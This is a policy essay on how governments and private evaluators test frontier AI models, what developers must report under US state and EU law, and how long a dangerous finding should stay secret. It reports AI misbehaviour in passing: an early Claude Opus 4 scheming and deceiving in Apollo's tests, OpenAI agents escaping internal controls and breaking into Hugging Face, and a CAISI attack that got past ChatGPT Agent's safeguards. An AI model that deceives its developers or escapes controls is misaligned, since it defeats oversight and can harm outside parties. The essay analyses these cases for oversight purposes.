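NIST announced the agreements but did not publish them. It described information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but did not mention any step that a developer must take after a bad result or any right for CAISI to publish such a result.

In July 2025 CAISI and OpenAI used this partnership to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as OpenAI described that September. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an attack that got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's post. The arrangement worked well without a deadline because the fix was easy and OpenAI wanted to make it.

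CAISI also tests OpenAI's models for capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, where a fix is much less likely to take a day. Suppose its staff test a model three weeks before launch with the safeguards off, and it breaks into a simulated power company in most of its runs. They tell the developer, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments learn of the result through the taskforce. The developer could postpone the launch, or it could launch on time and argue that customers will only get the version with safeguards. That is a fair argument if the safeguards are good, but nothing NIST has announced requires the developer to show that they are.

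### UK AISI and the private evaluators

Developers also give UK AISI access voluntarily. From May 2025 its staff attacked the safeguards that keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. BrainAI Pro's summary describes weekly testing, with access to tools that OpenAI does not release. Here too the developer got the results in time to use them.

UK AISI also publishes some of its findings, including those from its December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which its staff ran with the cyber safeguards switched off. Its general terms with developers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company sees a draft before publication or can remove passages. UK AISI is not a regulator, and it leaves the decision to release a model to the company.

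Private evaluators work under whatever terms they can get, and even the same evaluator's terms may differ from one model to the next. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, and said that no company had had approval power over the other reports on its website.

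Apollo's best-known bad result came in 2025, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often in testing that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. It said it had since largely fixed the problem, and it released a later version. This is about as well as a voluntary arrangement can work. But Anthropic was free to ignore the advice, and more training could reduce the model's tendency to scheme and deceive, which is not true of most dangerous capabilities.

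| | CAISI | UK AISI | METR and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the result | The developer, and other agencies through TRAINS | The developer, and the public for some tests | The developer, and the public for some tests |
| Who may publish | Terms not public; the White House halted publication in June 2026 | Terms not public; it has published many results | Depends on the contract |
| Who reviews the draft | Not public | Not public | OpenAI had to approve METR's GPT-5 report |
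| Safeguards removed for testing | Frequently | For some tests | Depends on the contract |
| What must follow a bad result | No announced duty | Nothing; the company decides on release | Nothing; Anthropic chose to act on Apollo's advice |

### The June order and its 30 days

President Trump changed the American system on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He had called off the signing of an earlier version, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

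The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process that works roughly like this:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
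3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules apply.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as running up to the model's release. If a developer planned to give a model to 40 banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. The partners would then have a month to find and close their own security holes before the public could use the model. The order sets no minimum length for this head start, so a developer could release the model to the public the day after the partners got it.

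The process covers only cyber capabilities. If a model gave real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, it would not be covered, so the 30 days would not apply. CAISI could still test it under its own agreement. The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent. BGR noted that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation.

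The order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This is different from the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The Treasury's clearinghouse would handle a flaw in a hospital's billing program, but not a report that a new model can break into hospitals.

The order includes no instructions for responding to a dangerous test result. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement for releasing a model. On paper, a developer could therefore release a model that got an alarming score.

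Later in June the government went further, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called it the government's first such request before a launch. CNBC then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable cyber models, lists the companies had previously drawn up themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* pairs this report with a White House official's reply that participation is voluntary and that the government does not approve releases. Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, but the government had by then forced Anthropic to take down Fable 5, so a company would be taking a risk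 by treating a request as optional.

Officials can therefore impose serious consequences for a bad result, but at their own discretion rather than under any agreement. Developers can't predict the consequences of a given score, which may make some more careful and others reluctant to submit a model at all.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI's position had begun to weaken before the order. In April 2026 the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job and replaced him with Chris Fall. Burns had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Within a week of CAISI's May announcement, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement page from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

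The week after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The same people said the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

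Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI and give it more resources, which is unusual for a company whose products CAISI examines. One likely reason is that OpenAI preferred CAISI to the security agencies, since analysts told the *Journal* that companies might fear those agencies would slow them down.

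By early August the administration had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. It tests whether models can discover software vulnerabilities or support sophisticated cyberattacks, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The White House did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios.

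The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. Another group, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the national cyber director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

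In November the Associated Press described what remained of CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting as director. The centre was still not publishing its research, although members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

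Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. The story gives no example of this, and the fear itself is not evidence. But because the results are secret, outsiders could not check whether anyone had softened a finding. Other people thought working closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

It is reasonable to keep some results back, since a warning that names a model can also help attackers. That risk justifies checking each report before publication, but not halting all of them, including results for weak models. It hardly applies to the framework, since a reader could learn how the review works without learning how to attack anything. According to the *Journal*, the halt was to last while officials carried out the order. They finished the framework in August, and CAISSI was still silent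 in November.

### Which government tests first

Britain's testing institute has more money and, after June, more freedom to publish. But the models are American, and in September 2026 it emerged that the US government wanted to see them first.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This is better evidence than most reporting on the American system because an official from each government supported it.

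The request came from the national cyber director's office, which had halted CAISI's reports. The senior official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, on the ground that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Earlier that month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times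 within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The American argument is the usual one for giving defenders a head start. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model from UK AISI than from most recipients, because the institute exists to test models and has long handled unreleased ones. Withholding the model also has a downside for the United States, because two institutes with different methods may catch what one misses. In 2024 the American institute had planned to work with the British one when advising developers.

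On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Reuters story, which had no immediate comment from the companies or the White House. Access had depended on an informal request, and it returned informally too. An institute that tests by invitation can suddenly lose access to a model without anyone breaking an agreement.

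### Why an evaluator can't set a deadline

The woman who found the router bug had bought the router in a shop, so she did not need permission to test it. Her threat to publish gave the vendor a reason to write the patch. A contracted evaluator who finds a dangerous capability usually cannot make that threat.

An outside tester works on a model that the developer has not released, often a version without safeguards that it will never release. The developer decides whether she gets access, for how long and with what tools. She needs another invitation to test the next model.

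An evaluator's contract may also limit what she can publish. A security researcher can set a 90-day disclosure deadline without the vendor's agreement, but an evaluator has to negotiate her terms before she knows what she will find. If the contract requires the developer's approval to publish, the restriction doesn't expire automatically. Trying to publish without approval risks an injunction like the one in the Megamos case.

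Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside tester evaluates models for four developers, each paying her $500,000 a year. One of them ignores her warning and refuses to let her publish it. If she breaks her contract by publishing, she loses that client and perhaps the other three, who will wonder whether she would do the same to them. Publishing would therefore cost her up to $2 million a year, before any legal fees. The developer can work this out too, so it won't expect her to carry out a threat to publish.

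Refusing payment makes a tester only partly independent. METR has said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fees to lose, but it still needs access to their models. CAISI, a government tester, also has no fees to lose but depends on voluntary access, and the White House could stop its reports without asking any developer.

Once the model is on sale, an evaluator can buy access, look for jailbreaks and publish them on her own schedule. For safeguard flaws, this gives her back much of the freedom an ordinary researcher has. It helps less with a dangerous capability, because the customer's version may refuse the requests that revealed it. She would then have to defeat the safeguards before she could repeat the test, and the company might reasonably reply that a refusal is what it promised.

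An evaluator has some influence because developers like to cite outside tests when they launch a model. If a respected evaluator withdrew or declined to have its name used, journalists and officials would probably notice. This influence is greatest over companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those companies may need the least persuading.

### Terms that would give evaluators more freedom

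Before testing begins, an evaluator could ask for an independence clause that secures her right to publish. She might agree to show the developer her draft and wait, say, 30 days before publishing. The developer could ask her to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not her conclusions. If they disagreed about a passage, a third party with the necessary clearance would decide. The clause would also bar the developer from cutting off her access in retaliation.

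That last promise would be hard to enforce, because a developer can always find another reason not to invite the evaluator back. It can also hire a competitor who doesn't insist on the clause. Independence clauses would work better if several large evaluators refused to work without one, or if a government required one before accepting a developer's tests. Meanwhile, an evaluator can at least tell readers who had to approve the report, as METR did with GPT-5.

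Developers could instead let outside evaluators work inside the company, with continuing access to its models and staff. An embedded evaluator would see a dangerous capability emerge during training, perhaps months before a launch, and would notice if the company ignored a warning. But she would also see much more confidential information, and OpenAI demanded approval of METR's GPT-5 report because it had shared sensitive information. Without a clause protecting her right to publish, she could end up able to say less than any other outsider despite knowing more. Her presence might still help if she could report a finding directly to a government, but her contract would have to spell out that right.

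Publishing a summary is less demanding for everyone involved. A developer can print an evaluator's main conclusion in its system card, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice, though this is easier when the developer can add that it has fixed the fault. The summary would be more trustworthy if the evaluator wrote it and marked anything the developer removed.

Governments could do something similar without revealing a model's most dangerous skills. CAISI could publish a short notice for each review, giving the model, the dates, whether the testers had a version without safeguards, whether they asked for changes before release, and whether the developer made them. Under the present framework, the public may not even learn that a review happened.

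## What the law already requires developers to report

Under a testing agreement, the developer decides what to do after a bad result. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that take part of that decision away from the biggest developers. All four require companies to report certain harms quickly, but none clearly requires a prompt report when a test reveals a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

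Suppose that on 5 January 2027 a company's testers find that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, and the company plans to launch the model on 1 April. What does the company have to report, and to whom?

### Duties that begin with an incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois borrowed most of its definitions. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois House passed the state's bill by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises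 the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The three laws would probably not cover the biodesign tool from the first section, because its makers did not build it for general use.

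California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The January finding fits this definition well.

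However, the quick reports are for "critical safety incidents", which the law defines separately. A developer must report if:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour.

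The January finding is none of these, so no incident report is due. All three laws also require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that rule also applies only to critical safety incidents.

The California Legislature explained in its findings that incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Oddly, the law's definition of an incident leaves out the emergence of such a capability. Requiring reports of harm rather than danger sets a clearer rule and spares officials many doubtful reports, but the first compulsory report of a weapons capability may come after somebody has used it.

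### When the clock starts

Even after an incident, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got past internal controls in July 2026, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August.

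California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August if the law covered this incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours after a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under that rule, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Because these deadlines depend on when the company detects the incident, a company that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline.

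This was an incident, not a capability finding, but even so California's definition may not cover it. Unless it caused injuries or enormous damage, only the deception clause could apply. METR found that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which is not obviously one "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, so the exception for tests might not help OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived the company and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

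### Duties that begin with a risk assessment

Other duties apply even when no harm has occurred. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and how it responds when a model crosses one. In Illinois this duty begins in 2028. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

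The January finding would therefore become public on 1 April, 86 days after the test. Postponing the launch because of the finding would be more careful, but it would also delay the public report. Giving the model to outside testers would not bring the date forward, because the laws don't count that as deployment.

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. The state could therefore learn of the January finding by the end of March. But the company could argue that the danger comes from outsiders using the model after launch, so the summary need not mention it. That argument is weaker if the company's own scientists already use the model in their work, since one of them could misuse it.

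The company could also rely on an exclusion. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer could reverse the government's argument in the *Progressive* case and claim that a model's answer poses no catastrophic risk under the law because each part of it is in a library. That argument probably fails if the model did the hard work of combining the parts, because the library would not then hold the answer in "substantially similar form." No court has settled the question.

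The published report may reveal very little, because a developer can redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Withholding details of a finding about a pathogen from the public is sensible, but no provision automatically sends the unredacted passage to an official, so the state may learn no more than the public does.

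The company may say nothing in January, but it may not announce that testing found no cause for concern, because the laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The notice can arrive before release, but it concerns the model's scale and need not include a dangerous test result.

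The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. As in the American laws, the trigger is harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the AI Office their safety frameworks. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to make a first incident report, depending on the harm.

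They must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks when they put it on the European market. The January finding belongs in that report. The AI Office would receive more than California does, because the developer has to explain its evaluations and safeguards to the regulator, not just summarise them for the public. But the AI Office would still normally receive the finding around the launch date, and the developer would generally file no report on a model it never sold in Europe.

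| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident, such as a death |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
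| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Duty based on risk assessment | Public summary at release; internal-use summary about every three months | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Model report to the AI Office at release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
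| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public-records law | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| The January finding | No incident report; public summary on 1 April | Same | Same | No incident report; model report at launch in Europe |

California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large ones.

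The state offices that receive these reports also probably lack expertise in AI. California's Office of Emergency Services deals with disasters such as wildfires, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both may pass incident reports to the federal government but are not required to. In New York, a drafting error may leave internal-use summaries open to disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to submit these summaries under section 1422, but its exemption from disclosure refers to summaries made under section 1421.

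A modest amendment would cover the January finding. The laws already require large developers to define the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. A legislature could also require a confidential report within, say, 15 days of a test showing that a model has crossed one. Companies might set their thresholds higher in response, so officials would need some power to object to those thresholds.

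### Federal law

Merken and Scarcella found in mid-September 2026 that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. President Biden's order, since rescinded, had come closest by requiring developers of the largest models to send the government their safety test results.

The remaining federal rules were written for other purposes. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a test result is not a cybersecurity incident. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. A bill pending in Congress in September would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and another proposal would impose a general duty of care. If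 Congress passes a reporting law, the three states can let developers follow it instead of state incident rules, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

### What developers have promised

Some developers have promised in their own frameworks to tell a government about a dangerous model. Under its Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if it assessed that a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and where sharing would help the development of safe AI.

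Under that promise, Google's staff would decide whether the model in the January finding had reached the level. They would then add safeguards, and if they judged the safeguards good enough, the risk would no longer be unmitigated and the promise would not apply. Even if it did apply, Google had promised only to aim to share information, with no deadline. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was firmer, because the company promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its ordinary standard. That trigger depended on how dangerous the model was before safeguards, which is what a capability finding measures, but the promise had no deadline either.

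The state laws make such promises more important, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that hides an incident. An attorney general could probably enforce "we will notify", but it seems hard to prove that a company broke a promise only to aim for something. Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

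Vague promises are common. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The scoring involved judgement, the benchmark was demanding for a young industry, and a company may do more than it has written down. But a state can enforce the written promise, and the penalty gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

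### Evaluators and employees

None of these laws requires an outside evaluator to report. If a contractor had made the January finding, the duties would still fall on the developer. The contractor could use the public reporting channel that each state must set up, but that channel is for reports of critical safety incidents, and officials have to review only those from developers.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its transparency and framework duties. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents. If the company had left the January finding out of a summary, the auditor might notice and would have to describe the omission if it was material. But the audit is annual, the company can impose confidentiality requirements, and the state receives a redacted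 copy of the report.

In California and Illinois, a developer may not stop staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created the danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

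An employee could take the January finding to a federal agency the next day, although the company has no duty to do so. But these laws protect employees, and a contracted evaluator may not count as an employee. A state law also cannot excuse someone who sends Restricted Data to a person without a clearance. New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section. A National Law Review account that seems to describe the earlier version lists a ban on retaliation and broader reporting triggers, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a critical failure of controls. Even those triggers would not have covered a capability found in a test.

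## How long silence is justified

Someone who has reported a dangerous capability to a government still has to decide how long to keep it from everyone else. Since there is no patch release to wait for, the finder can base the decision on whether the finding is still secret and whether defenders are using the time. If attackers already have the capability, silence hides it only from their potential victims, and silence only postpones the harm if defenders are doing nothing.

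Even when both answers are good, silence leaves some people unable to protect themselves. A small water company, for example, cannot decide to take its old control system offline if it doesn't know about the danger. The finder should therefore stay quiet for another month only if the harm that defenders are likely to prevent in that month exceeds the harm to people who could have protected themselves. To apply this rule, she needs some idea of how long such secrets last.

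### How long software secrets last

The best evidence comes from software flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that much of the web relied on, went unnoticed for about three years. In 2014, a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently, within days of each other. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw.

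*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined the private collection of a group that finds software flaws and writes exploits, the code used to attack them. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The collection held 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, of which 127 had enough data to estimate a lifetime. On average, the flaws behind those 127 stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the collection in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days.

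*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. It counts a flaw as rediscovered if a different party also reported it, which happened to 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only 2 cases among 57 flaws, but its records are unreliable and credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders.

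These are corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original estimate of 15% to 20% within a year. Soon afterwards, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the paper. The revision removed duplicates that Google's automated testing system had filed against its own reports, and repeat reports from the same person. It also dropped a claim that up to a third of the unpatched flaws detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the American government had kept secret.

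### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is largest over short periods, as the table shows. Its second row gives rates calculated from RAND's 6.9-year average, assuming the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Flaws that others found | Within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's collection, typical period | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| RAND's collection, implied by the 6.9-year average | 3.5% | 13.5% |
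| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

RAND's data therefore yield two quite different annual rates. The lower rate is a median across years, so a few bad years hardly affect it, and it includes flaws whose status nobody could establish. The higher rate leaves out flaws that programmers removed without noticing and flaws in products that nobody maintains. Over a full year, the higher rate falls within the range that Herr and colleagues found, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, though a large gap remains over 90 days.

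Part of that gap probably exists because the two studies used different kinds of flaws. RAND's group selected flaws that would be useful against real targets and had the skill to find obscure ones. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the makers, which are probably easier to find on average. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, fit this explanation. Participants reported the most severe flaws more than once 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next tier.

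The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a flaw as found when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted a second private report to the maker. The second method can detect few rediscoveries after a patch, because few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) similarly reports that slower patches for the public version of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, gave hunters more time to find the same flaws. The lack of reports after a patch may explain why Chrome's rediscovery rate barely rises after three months, and people may have kept finding the flaws after the reports stopped.

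Neither study counts the hostile agencies that find the same flaws and say nothing, though these should worry a finder most. Critics of government secrecy want to know how often this happens, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Ablon and Bogart used public discovery as a substitute and called the assumption behind it weak. Both studies also leave out theft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and one of the flaws they exploited made the WannaCry worm possible.

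AI has probably shortened these lifetimes since 2017. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), researchers had AI models search the core of Windows repeatedly. One experiment produced 324 findings that still worked on the September 2026 update, but they covered only 125 different flaws, so the runs found each flaw two to three times on average. Repeated runs aren't independent finders, but an attacker may be able to run the same models. However, the main experiment found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the first nine months of 2026. AI tools may find the same flaws as each other but miss many that other people find.

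### A worked illustration

Let *m* be the average number of months until others have the finding, whether through a leak, a theft or a model of their own. If the chance of this is the same every month, the chance that the finding is still secret after *t* months is exp(−*t*/*m*), where exp means a power of the constant *e*, about 2.718. Let *b* be the harm that a month of private preparation averts while the secret holds, and *c* the monthly cost of leaving the public uninformed. Another silent month is worthwhile as long as

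exp(−*t*/*m*) > *c*/*b*

Silence should therefore end after *m* ln(*b*/*c*) months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If *m* is RAND's 6.9 years and *b* is three times *c*, silence would last more than seven and a half years. That is far too long for an AI capability, because other people can train their own model instead of having to find the capability in the same product. UK AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag is a better guide. It was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has shortened since, so the illustration uses 7 months and 4 months.

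Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can break into the control systems of water companies. A government quietly warns the 40 largest companies, and each month of their work averts $30 million of expected harm. Hundreds of smaller companies don't know about the danger. If told, they could avert $10 million a month by disconnecting old equipment.

If *m* is 4, the finding has a 61% chance of still being secret after two months, so another month of silence is worth about $18 million on average and costs $10 million. Its value falls to $11 million after four months and to less than $9 million after five, so silence should end after 4.4 months. If *m* is 7, it should end after 7.7 months. In both cases, the chance that the finding is still secret has by then fallen to one in three.

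The finder needs a date only because she cannot see whether the secret has held. If she could check each month that nobody else had the finding, her situation would be the same each month, and she could stay silent while the water companies were still making good use of the time. Ablon and Bogart list questions that Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, set out in 2014 for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret. One was how likely officials were to know if somebody else was exploiting it. If the finder of a dangerous capability could be confident of knowing this, a longer embargo would be justified, but such confidence will be rare.

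### Changing the assumptions

The formula is precise, but nobody can measure *b* or *c* well. It is easy to overstate *b* by counting everything the water companies do in a month, when most of that work could continue after an announcement. *b* should include only the harm averted by doing the work before attackers hear of the capability. The other assumptions are also weak, and the table shows how the result changes with them. In the table, *b* is three times *c* except where a row gives a different ratio.

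| Assumption | End of silence, *m* = 4 | End of silence, *m* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4.4 months | 7.7 months |
| *b* is only 1.5 times *c* | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| *b* is 10 times *c* | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| The benefit of preparation halves every four months | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Leaks are an extra risk, and alone would take 14 months on average | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Half of such findings get out at once, and the rest last twice as long | 3.2 | 5.7 |
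| Others always catch up on exactly the average date | 4.0 | 7.0 |

If *b* is no greater than *c*, the finder should tell the public immediately.

The assumption that the monthly chance of discovery is constant matters less than it might seem, though for software the risk does seem to be higher early on. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) used the rate at which programmers revise open-source code to estimate how likely someone is to find a flaw in it. Much of the chance fell in the first few versions after a release. RAND's data may show the same pattern, since a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years, and at a constant rate that would have taken about two.

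AI developers, by contrast, may be nowhere near a rival's capability for months and then reach it together when they release their next models. But even if they all caught up on exactly the average date, the result would change by less than a month.

By contrast, the answer changes several-fold with the ratio of *b* to *c*. The benefit of preparation is also unlikely to stay constant, because the largest water companies will probably fix their worst security holes first. If the value of their work halves every four months, silence should end after 3.5 months even with the longer lag.

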